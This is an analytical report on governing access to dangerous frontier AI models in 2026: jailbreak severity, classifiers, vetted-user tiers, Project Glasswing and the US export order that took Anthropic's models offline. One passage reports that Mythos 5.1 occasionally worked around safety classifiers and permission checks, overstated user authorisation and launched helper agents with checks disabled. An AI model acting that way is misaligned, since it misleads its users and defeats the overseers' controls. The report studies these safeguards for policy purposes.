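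The draft commits Anthropic to deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a critical jailbreak, the most severe kind, but it doesn't specify a level at which public service must end. The developer should probably suspend public access to the affected capability at once after a critical jailbreak, unless it can block the method within hours. By definition, such a method would be powerful, broad, easy to use and easy to obtain, so many attackers could use it during each day of delay.

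If a jailbreak were of high but not critical severity, the developer could first widen the classifier's safety margin to block a whole subject, as Anthropic did with biology at Fable 5's launch. Customers working on other subjects could then keep using the model. This would work only if the classifier still recognised the subject. If the jailbreak disguised a cyberattack as a cookery question, for example, the developer would have to withdraw the model until it had a fix. The developer would normally fix low- and medium-severity jailbreaks without interrupting service, though several of them could together pose a more serious risk.

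A written threshold for ending service would help only if the developer did not do all the scoring itself, because others may dispute its scores. Anthropic considered the Amazon finding minor, and even its small model Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one attack demonstration in the report. The US government still issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. Later in June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described the severity of the finding as still contested.

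### When the model acts without authorisation

Misuse classifiers are designed to detect dangerous requests and answers, so they are unlikely to flag a model that exceeds its authority during an innocent task, such as tidying a hospital's records.

These classifiers can still help when the model's unauthorised action is a cyberattack. A probe reads the model's activations and a classifier can inspect its output, so they may detect attack code that the user never asked for. This may be why OpenAI believes its production safeguards would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. But Anthropic built its cybersecurity classifiers from examples of prohibited exchanges and likely jailbreaks, so their success against human attackers is weak evidence that they would detect a model that departs from a legitimate task.

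A model may also interfere with the safeguards. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with a few in which the model started helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. At that rate, 10 million completions could include up to 1,000 such cases. The model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of pursuing a goal of its own.

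Rerouting protects less against a model exceeding its instructions than against misuse. Opus 4.8 is much worse than Mythos 5 at cyberattacks, so sending it a malicious request reduces the possible harm. But Anthropic rated the two models' overall alignment as roughly comparable, so Opus 4.8 may be about as likely to exceed its instructions.

For this kind of failure, OpenAI relies on Astra's separate monitor for unauthorised actions, though it does not consider this a substitute for a well-behaved model. If a developer had halted training because a model ignored its limits, a wider safety margin would solve little, because it would block more user requests but the model could still misbehave during permitted tasks.

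## Access tiers and vetted users

Classifiers strict enough for the general public also block many security professionals, who often need a model to do the same things an attacker would. Developers therefore offer access tiers, which differ in who the developer admits, which safeguards it lifts for them, and what it monitors afterwards. A developer can adjust one of these to make up for another, for example by admitting more people to a tier that lifts fewer safeguards. For a halted model, a restricted tier could give defenders much of the benefit while keeping the full model away from almost everyone else.

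### The safety claim behind a restricted tier

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls the justification for such a tier "trust-based access". It is the claim that the people who get the model will not use it in a way that risks the severe harm in question. A developer making this claim does not have to show that the model would refuse a dangerous request, since the purpose of the tier is to remove some refusals. The claim is about the users, and it holds only if several things are true:

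- The identity checks are sound. Applicants are who they claim to be, and someone the developer has banned cannot return under another name.
- The accounts are secure, so an attacker cannot steal a vetted user's login.
- Nobody resells, shares or leaks access.
- Insiders are honest, including staff at the customer, the developer and their contractors.
- If someone does misuse the model, the developer notices before the harm becomes serious.

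OpenAI suggests many ways to test whether a model resists jailbreaks, such as having experts attack it and rewarding members of the public who find jailbreaks. It suggests only one way to test trust-based access, which is to admit wider groups gradually and watch for abuse. This is a weak test for irreversible harms. It also depends on the monitoring, because a developer that misses abuse will have the same clean record as one whose users are all honest.

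Even when nearly every user is honest, the number of users matters. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, admits 150 organisations to its halted model Osprey, and each user has a one in 20,000 chance per year of leaking or misusing access. With 75 users per organisation, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 43%:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)<sup>11,250</sup> ≈ 0.43

With 25 users per organisation, it falls to 17%. The one in 20,000 figure is made up, but 75 and 25 are the limits Anthropic sets for its two most permissive cybersecurity tiers.

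### Project Glasswing

The best-known restricted release is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

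Anthropic withheld the model from general release because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to develop those safeguards on a less capable model first. It also expected other developers to catch up soon and wanted defenders to use the time before then.

The launch partners were 11 large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Partners could scan their own and open-source software for flaws and test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

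In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. Partners then moved to Mythos 5, although after the June export order Anthropic needed US government approval to restore their access.

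The restricted model has since become a more ordinary product, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

### What the defenders found and fixed

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The Hacker News (2026) reported 6,202 flaws of that severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Repairs were much slower. By Anthropic's own count, as of 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, about 6% (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

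The argument for giving defenders a halted model is that they would get its capabilities before attackers do. This is called differential access, and it protects people only if defenders use their lead to repair flaws. Even if maintainers made all 97 repairs in the six weeks after the launch, the remaining 1,499 would take almost two years at the same pace. That estimate is crude, since many reports were new and maintainers may well have sped up. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A growing list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous in itself, because anyone who stole it could find the flaws without the model.

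Less dangerous models can do some of the repair work. CyberScoop reported that people had used Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That figure probably can't be compared fairly with the 97, because a company can repair its own code at once, whereas Anthropic had to wait for open-source maintainers. Still, Larkfield could reserve Osprey for finding flaws that other models miss and leave much of the patching to its older model, Heron.

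### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

A small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, The Next Web wrote, citing a Bloomberg report of 21 April. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord where people gather information about unreleased models. They apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier ones.

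According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and the guess also drew on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had been using the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had access before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

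Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through one of its suppliers' systems, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The statement does not indicate that Anthropic's monitoring had found the group before Bloomberg did.

If the reports are accurate, at least three of the conditions for trust-based access failed: an insider helped, access leaked, and the developer did not detect it in time. Anthropic's choice of partners made no difference, because the group never applied. The group was apparently just curious, but a criminal could have taken the same route. Stricter rules for customers would not have closed that route, because it ran through one of Anthropic's suppliers. A developer serving a halted model to vetted users would have to apply the same checks to the companies that help it run the service.

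### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it announced further tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview.

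OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each tier allows. A user asks for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a tool for building websites, to check that a fix has worked. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer checks. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the attack and a vulnerable server to try it on. It refuses a request to run the attack against a live target, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

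OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Someone who stole a top-tier account would therefore gain little capability beyond the public model's, but would face far fewer refusals. OpenAI offered the model in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, with stronger identity checks and closer monitoring. OpenAI still blocked users with ordinary Trusted Access from using its models to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

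The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks and research into flaws, and only organisations can apply for it. OpenAI tells applicants that a purchase or contract does not guarantee admission to either tier.

Most Blue users get GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI rated Critical, with the same safeguards as the public. Blue users can get fewer refusals only within an organisation that OpenAI has also approved for Red. In September, OpenAI said Blue users would get advanced use of Astra after an initial group of testers, but at the end of November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also required Red approval. OpenAI has relaxed safeguards faster on its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, than on Astra.

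Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner's identity at login. OpenAI has corrected at least one fault in its identity verification process. It withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It said the fault was its own error, but did not say how many accounts were affected or report any misuse.

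### The tiers compared

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security professionals with three, and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. The table compares these levels with OpenAI's programmes, and draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's rules for applicants.

| Tier | Who may enter | What it unlocks | Conditions and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
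| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | About 50 organisations chosen by Anthropic | Mythos Preview for finding and fixing flaws | Defensive use; partners share lessons where they can |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations on paid plans | Malware analysis, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Multi-factor login; records kept for monitoring |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic |
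| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Also single sign-on and protection against malware |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026 | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised break-in tests, including on live systems | Stronger identity checks and misuse monitoring |
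| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Defensive work, usually without reduced safeguards on Astra | Physical key for individuals; no resale or use by customers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Authorised attacks and research, including with Astra | Further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which also accepts connections only from approved addresses |

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and attacks that destroy data on a large scale. Admission to a tier changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so someone cleared to test a bank's defences is still subject to the usual blocks on biology. If Osprey were dangerous in both fields, Larkfield could follow this example and vet users for each field separately.

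Monitoring is harder when the developer does not keep a customer's data. Anthropic stores requests to Mythos models for 30 days by default, but some customers have an exemption, called zero data retention, which they can keep when they use the restricted tiers for their own work. The company is building a system that would run automated checks on records that the customer stores. Until it is ready, Anthropic has less evidence for investigating suspected misuse by exempt customers, some of whom may have the most powerful access.

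### Giving users the results without the model

A developer can also let people benefit from a model without giving them control of it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model directly. From August, customers of Claude Security could have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not ask it to write an attack. Anthropic was also working with security companies that wanted to run Mythos 5 inside their products in the same way.

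This arrangement requires less trust in customers, because a dishonest one can do less harm. It still requires some, because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. A customer might copy an open-source program and submit it as its own to learn its weaknesses. If a halted model is skilled at cyberattack, a service that returns only results could still reach far more defenders than direct access, provided the developer checked who owned the code.

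### Who gets access first

The restricted programmes give AI companies power over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and security vendors were rushing to get such models into their products. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could help them protect their customers and also give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Selective access also lets the developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

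Small maintainers and defenders outside the United States have the most reason to complain. An attacker can exploit a flaw in one volunteer's program as easily as a flaw in Microsoft's code, but the volunteer has no staff to apply for access or handle the findings. Foreign organisations had to wait until at least June for a large expansion, and Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions.

Anthropic essentially replies that it started where each repair would protect the most people. A flaw fixed in Linux or a major browser also protects a small clinic abroad that has never heard of Glasswing. The company gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and later promised $35 million in credits for similar work. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools. It has also suggested that an independent body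 might be best placed to run such projects in the medium term.

This is a good reason for the order in which Anthropic admitted partners, at least for widely used software. It applies less to a hospital whose weaknesses come from how its own network is set up, because other organizations' repairs won't fix those. Model credits also don't give volunteers more time to review the model's reports.

OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers objective criteria and automated identity checks, which would give small teams access on the same terms as large ones. But OpenAI still uses discretion in granting access to its higher tiers. Its considerations include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, a criterion that probably favours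 established companies.

Both developers have to decide how widely to grant access. A wide programme is fairer and leaves fewer defenders waiting than a narrow one, but it is harder to police because there are more accounts to protect and less time to examine each applicant. Anthropic's later rules are a reasonable compromise. An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access, with a target of two days for a decision. Red Team Access takes weeks and requires more proof, but a small testing firm without the usual accreditations can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can provide evidence of recent work.

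### A contractor with two clients

Suppose a security contractor called Tarn applies to use Osprey during the halt. It has two clients, a hospital and the foreign ministry of another country, and wants to test both networks for weaknesses. Tarn is an honest company with secure accounts, and both clients have given permission. Tarn passes every identity check, but Larkfield still has to worry about what the ministry might do with Tarn's findings, and whether the ministry's government could force Tarn to hand over access.

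Anthropic's published criteria help only partly. In the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic listed the risks that someone could divert a capability or compel access to it, and promised more caution with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Tarn serves a foreign ministry, which is not strictly any of these, and also a hospital. By December Anthropic had dropped the list from its guide, so a contractor in Tarn's position would know less about how Anthropic would decide.

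Larkfield could approve each service separately, as Anthropic does. Under Anthropic's rules for a managed service, Tarn's staff would operate the model and the hospital would receive only a finished report. Larkfield could approve that service for the hospital and refuse it for the ministry. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers do not cover a contractor's customers, and OpenAI directs services for outsiders to a separate partner programme.

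Separate approvals would control how Tarn uses Osprey but not what its staff learn from it. While testing the hospital's systems, they might find an unknown flaw in software that thousands of other organisations use. They could describe it to the ministry without using the model again. Larkfield could reduce this risk by requiring Tarn to report such flaws to the software's maker immediately, but the information would remain useful to an attacker until users installed a fix.

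Refusing the ministry altogether would leave a legitimate defender with weaker protection. A better option might be to scan the ministry's own code and return only the flaws and suggested repairs, while giving the hospital the fuller service. Larkfield should make both services conditional on keeping records of how Tarn uses Osprey. Without those records, Larkfield could not tell whether Tarn had used the model on a network that belonged to neither client.

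## Governments that decide who may be served

In all the tiers described so far, the developer chose the users, sometimes after consulting officials. In June 2026 the US government took over part of that choice at two companies. It ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals, and it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved customers at first. Neither intervention ordered a company to stop training, so Anthropic could still train a successor during the weeks when no customer could use Fable 5.

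| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Project Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Approved partners |
| 1 July | Public | Approved organisations | Approved partners |
| 9 July | Public | Approved organisations | Public |

### The order of 12 June

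The order followed a warning from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon had tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

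An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic left the models up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, in any country, could have access to either model. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had disconnected every customer.

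The order formally restricted foreigners but in effect recalled the models, and Lutnick seems to have wanted that result. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei phoned him that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### Why a ban on foreign users removed everyone

US export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents, so a developer applying it needs to know a user's citizenship or immigration status. The user's location, internet address or payment card doesn't show this. An engineer in Ohio on a temporary work visa could not use Fable 5, even though a permanent resident at the next desk could.

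Checking nationality is harder when the customer is a business. A company may build Fable 5 into its own software, so that Anthropic sees requests from one corporate account and knows nothing about the employee making each request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for hidden connections to the model in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to verify nationality on the day.

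The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that applying controls to such staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

If Larkfield had notice of a nationality rule and served its halted model Osprey only to organisations with 25 named users each, it could check everyone's immigration status before the first login. It could not check every user of a public service in an afternoon, and checking them in advance would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people. Such a rule is therefore workable for a small tier, but will probably act as a general ban on a mass product.

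### The government's reasons

Lutnick cited export laws in his letter but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The publicly known reasons come from later statements, several of them anonymous.

In the fullest public account at the time, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials called the controls a last resort. Another source told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

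Some officials had lost trust in Anthropic before Fable 5's release. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan attribute this account to The Washington Post, which also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

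Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments.

Anthropic disputes the seriousness of the finding. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. It says every model it tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. If this is right, the order kept little from attackers in the case that prompted it, because they could use other models, including Kimi K2.7, which the US government could not withdraw through licensing.

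Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders support it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 100 security researchers objected to the ban.

The comparison with weaker models doesn't fully answer the government's worry, however. Fable 5 was better at cyberattack than any other model on sale, so a method that got past its safeguards on a minor task might also have worked on a more dangerous one. Anthropic replied that the method had reached only its safety margin, the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. Sacks said the same jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. The government doesn't appear to have published an evaluation that would settle the disagreement. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument about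 Amazon's report, though officials may have had other grounds.

The two sides disagree on whether the government had approved the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but a source close to the company told Axios only that officials had been notified several times and did not object. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all the major American developers had agreed by May to let CAISI test their models before release. But those agreements were voluntary, and a test that ends without a formal decision can lead to this kind of dispute.

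### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a single company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler said they also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

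The first legal difficulty is that Lutnick used a rule about particular countries to restrict people from every country. The second is that using a model remotely may not count as an "export". A customer of Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's or its cloud partners' machines. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

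The government could answer that distillation makes access nearly as good as possession, because a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Anyone with the machine-readable form of an ordinary program can reconstruct its source code with enough work, yet the regulations don't treat giving that form to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

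Another theory is that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. This fits the danger more closely, but it is a better argument for blocking them than for banning all use. Justifying a total ban would require showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

Rozenshtein considered the framework at least legally plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether the order was lawful.

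BIS has since released a general rule on remote access to computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule requires licences for certain chips bound for data centres that give large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The rule comes closer to controlling training than the June order did, because those companies could use the chips to train models, but it would not make an American developer halt its own training.

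### What Anthropic had to do to restore access

Commerce set no public criteria for lifting the order. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department what the criteria were, who would decide and on what timetable (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to review the model's behaviour with government specialists. CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as inadequate, an official told Axios, and agency heads then approved further fixes one by one. The main technical change was the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but without a published standard, outsiders can't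 tell which result satisfied the agencies.

The first relaxation, on 26 June, applied only to Mythos 5. Lutnick listed approved organisations in an annex to his letter and exempted them, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement. This avoided the nationality problem by approving employers instead of individuals. The list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

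The less restricted model therefore came back first. That order makes sense if the government trusted known users more than Fable 5's safeguards to prevent misuse by the public.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping to test them.
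- It would report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the safeguards it built in response.
- It would provide research teams and computing power for joint work on security.
- It would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick's letter also cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models and work with the government on how the company releases future ones. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises, according to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

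These conditions go well beyond repairing a classifier. By withdrawing a profitable product, the government gained influence over Anthropic's unreleased models, though it did not ask for limits on their training. It also kept influence over Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with officials about which Glasswing partners could return.

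The government removed the models in nine hours but took almost three weeks to let Fable 5 return. Fast removal is valuable when a model has a critical jailbreak, and a slow, careful return may be reasonable. But fast removal also makes a mistake more harmful, because the company must comply before anyone outside the government has examined the evidence. A rule for halted models could keep removal fast and reduce that risk by requiring officials to give the developer their evidence within a few days and to state what would end the suspension.

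### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

OpenAI faced a milder intervention that month. The company showed the government GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch, and officials asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and opened the preview to about 20 organisations on 26 June. It told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and the government gave feedback. General release followed on 9 July.

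OpenAI complied with the arrangement but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the best route to a wide release within weeks. A thirteen-day delay is a small sacrifice for that, but the harm would grow if every new model had to wait for approval with no deadline.

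The government was cautious even though OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its own Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The preview did not address OpenAI's internal use of the model, and a list of approved customers could not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI called its participation voluntary, though it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described the result as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that such a system lets officials favour one company over another, with no published criteria and no appeal. An official gave some grounds for that complaint in June by telling Axios that any model at or above Mythos' level would have to go through the administration.

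### How voluntary the 2 June executive order is

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed an order on government access to frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of cyber capabilities. Agencies must design a framework that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose trusted partners for early use.

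The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, so this access may begin well before a public launch. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

The framework is voluntary. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model. But section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including export control, so Lutnick's letter was compatible with the order even though it required a licence.

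When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer may legally decline, but it has to consider how Commerce might respond.

Companies also have to plan without public rules. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even which models it covered was unclear. The order's text gives officials no power to stop training. If an early test showed that a model in development was dangerous, they would have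 to persuade the developer to stop or use another law.

### Standing powers in Europe and the American states

The European Union has a more explicit power under Article 93 of its AI Act. The European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

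This power covers everyone in the EU market, so the Commission doesn't have to show that access to a model counts as an export or check users' nationality. It would also suit a halted model already on sale, because the Commission can request restricted availability instead of complete withdrawal. Article 93 doesn't mention stopping training. It lets the Commission request measures to reduce a systemic risk, which might conceivably cover training, but that use of the power would be much less certain than a recall.

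American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models when they deploy them and notify the state of serious incidents. It does not give officials a general power to approve or recall a model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have prohibited deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped that prohibition and follows California's approach.

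California's law could still affect a halt, because it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Larkfield promised in its framework to stop training Osprey at a certain threshold and then kept training, the state could seek a penalty. But the law would give the state little reason to object to Larkfield selling Osprey during the halt if the framework allowed it.

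## National security carve-outs for military and intelligence use

In June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's models, but governments also use AI models. A rule that restricts a halted model may include a carve-out, an exemption that lets a named use or user continue. A national security carve-out would let armed forces and intelligence agencies keep using a model that everyone else had lost access to, or use it without the safeguards that apply to the public.

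### Exclusions, licences and gaps

Lawmakers can exclude military use from a rule altogether, or they can include it and let an official license particular uses. Military use can also continue because the rule doesn't mention it.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, excludes AI systems in so far as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. The official justification, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, refers to the EU treaty's provision on national security and to the public international law that already applies to defence policy.

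The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If Larkfield, the invented developer, sold its halted model Osprey to the public and supplied a separate copy to an army, the Act would still cover the public service. If the European Commission asked Larkfield to withdraw Osprey, the army could probably keep its copy. This is uncertain because Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, while the Commission's recall power covers general-purpose models. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security. A police unit that used Osprey to look for a terrorist cell could claim to be protecting either.

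The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a similar exclusion. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes Article 3.2 as a blanket exemption for activities that protect national security interests, whoever carries them out. The European Commission (2025) notes that these activities must still be consistent with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would rarely apply to training either.

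The American export controls of June 2026 worked as a licence, and they affected intelligence agencies too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that some of the NSA could no longer use the model. Two days after that report, the Commerce Department approved a list of companies and federal agencies. A licence at least requires an official to decide, and that official can attach conditions or withdraw permission later.

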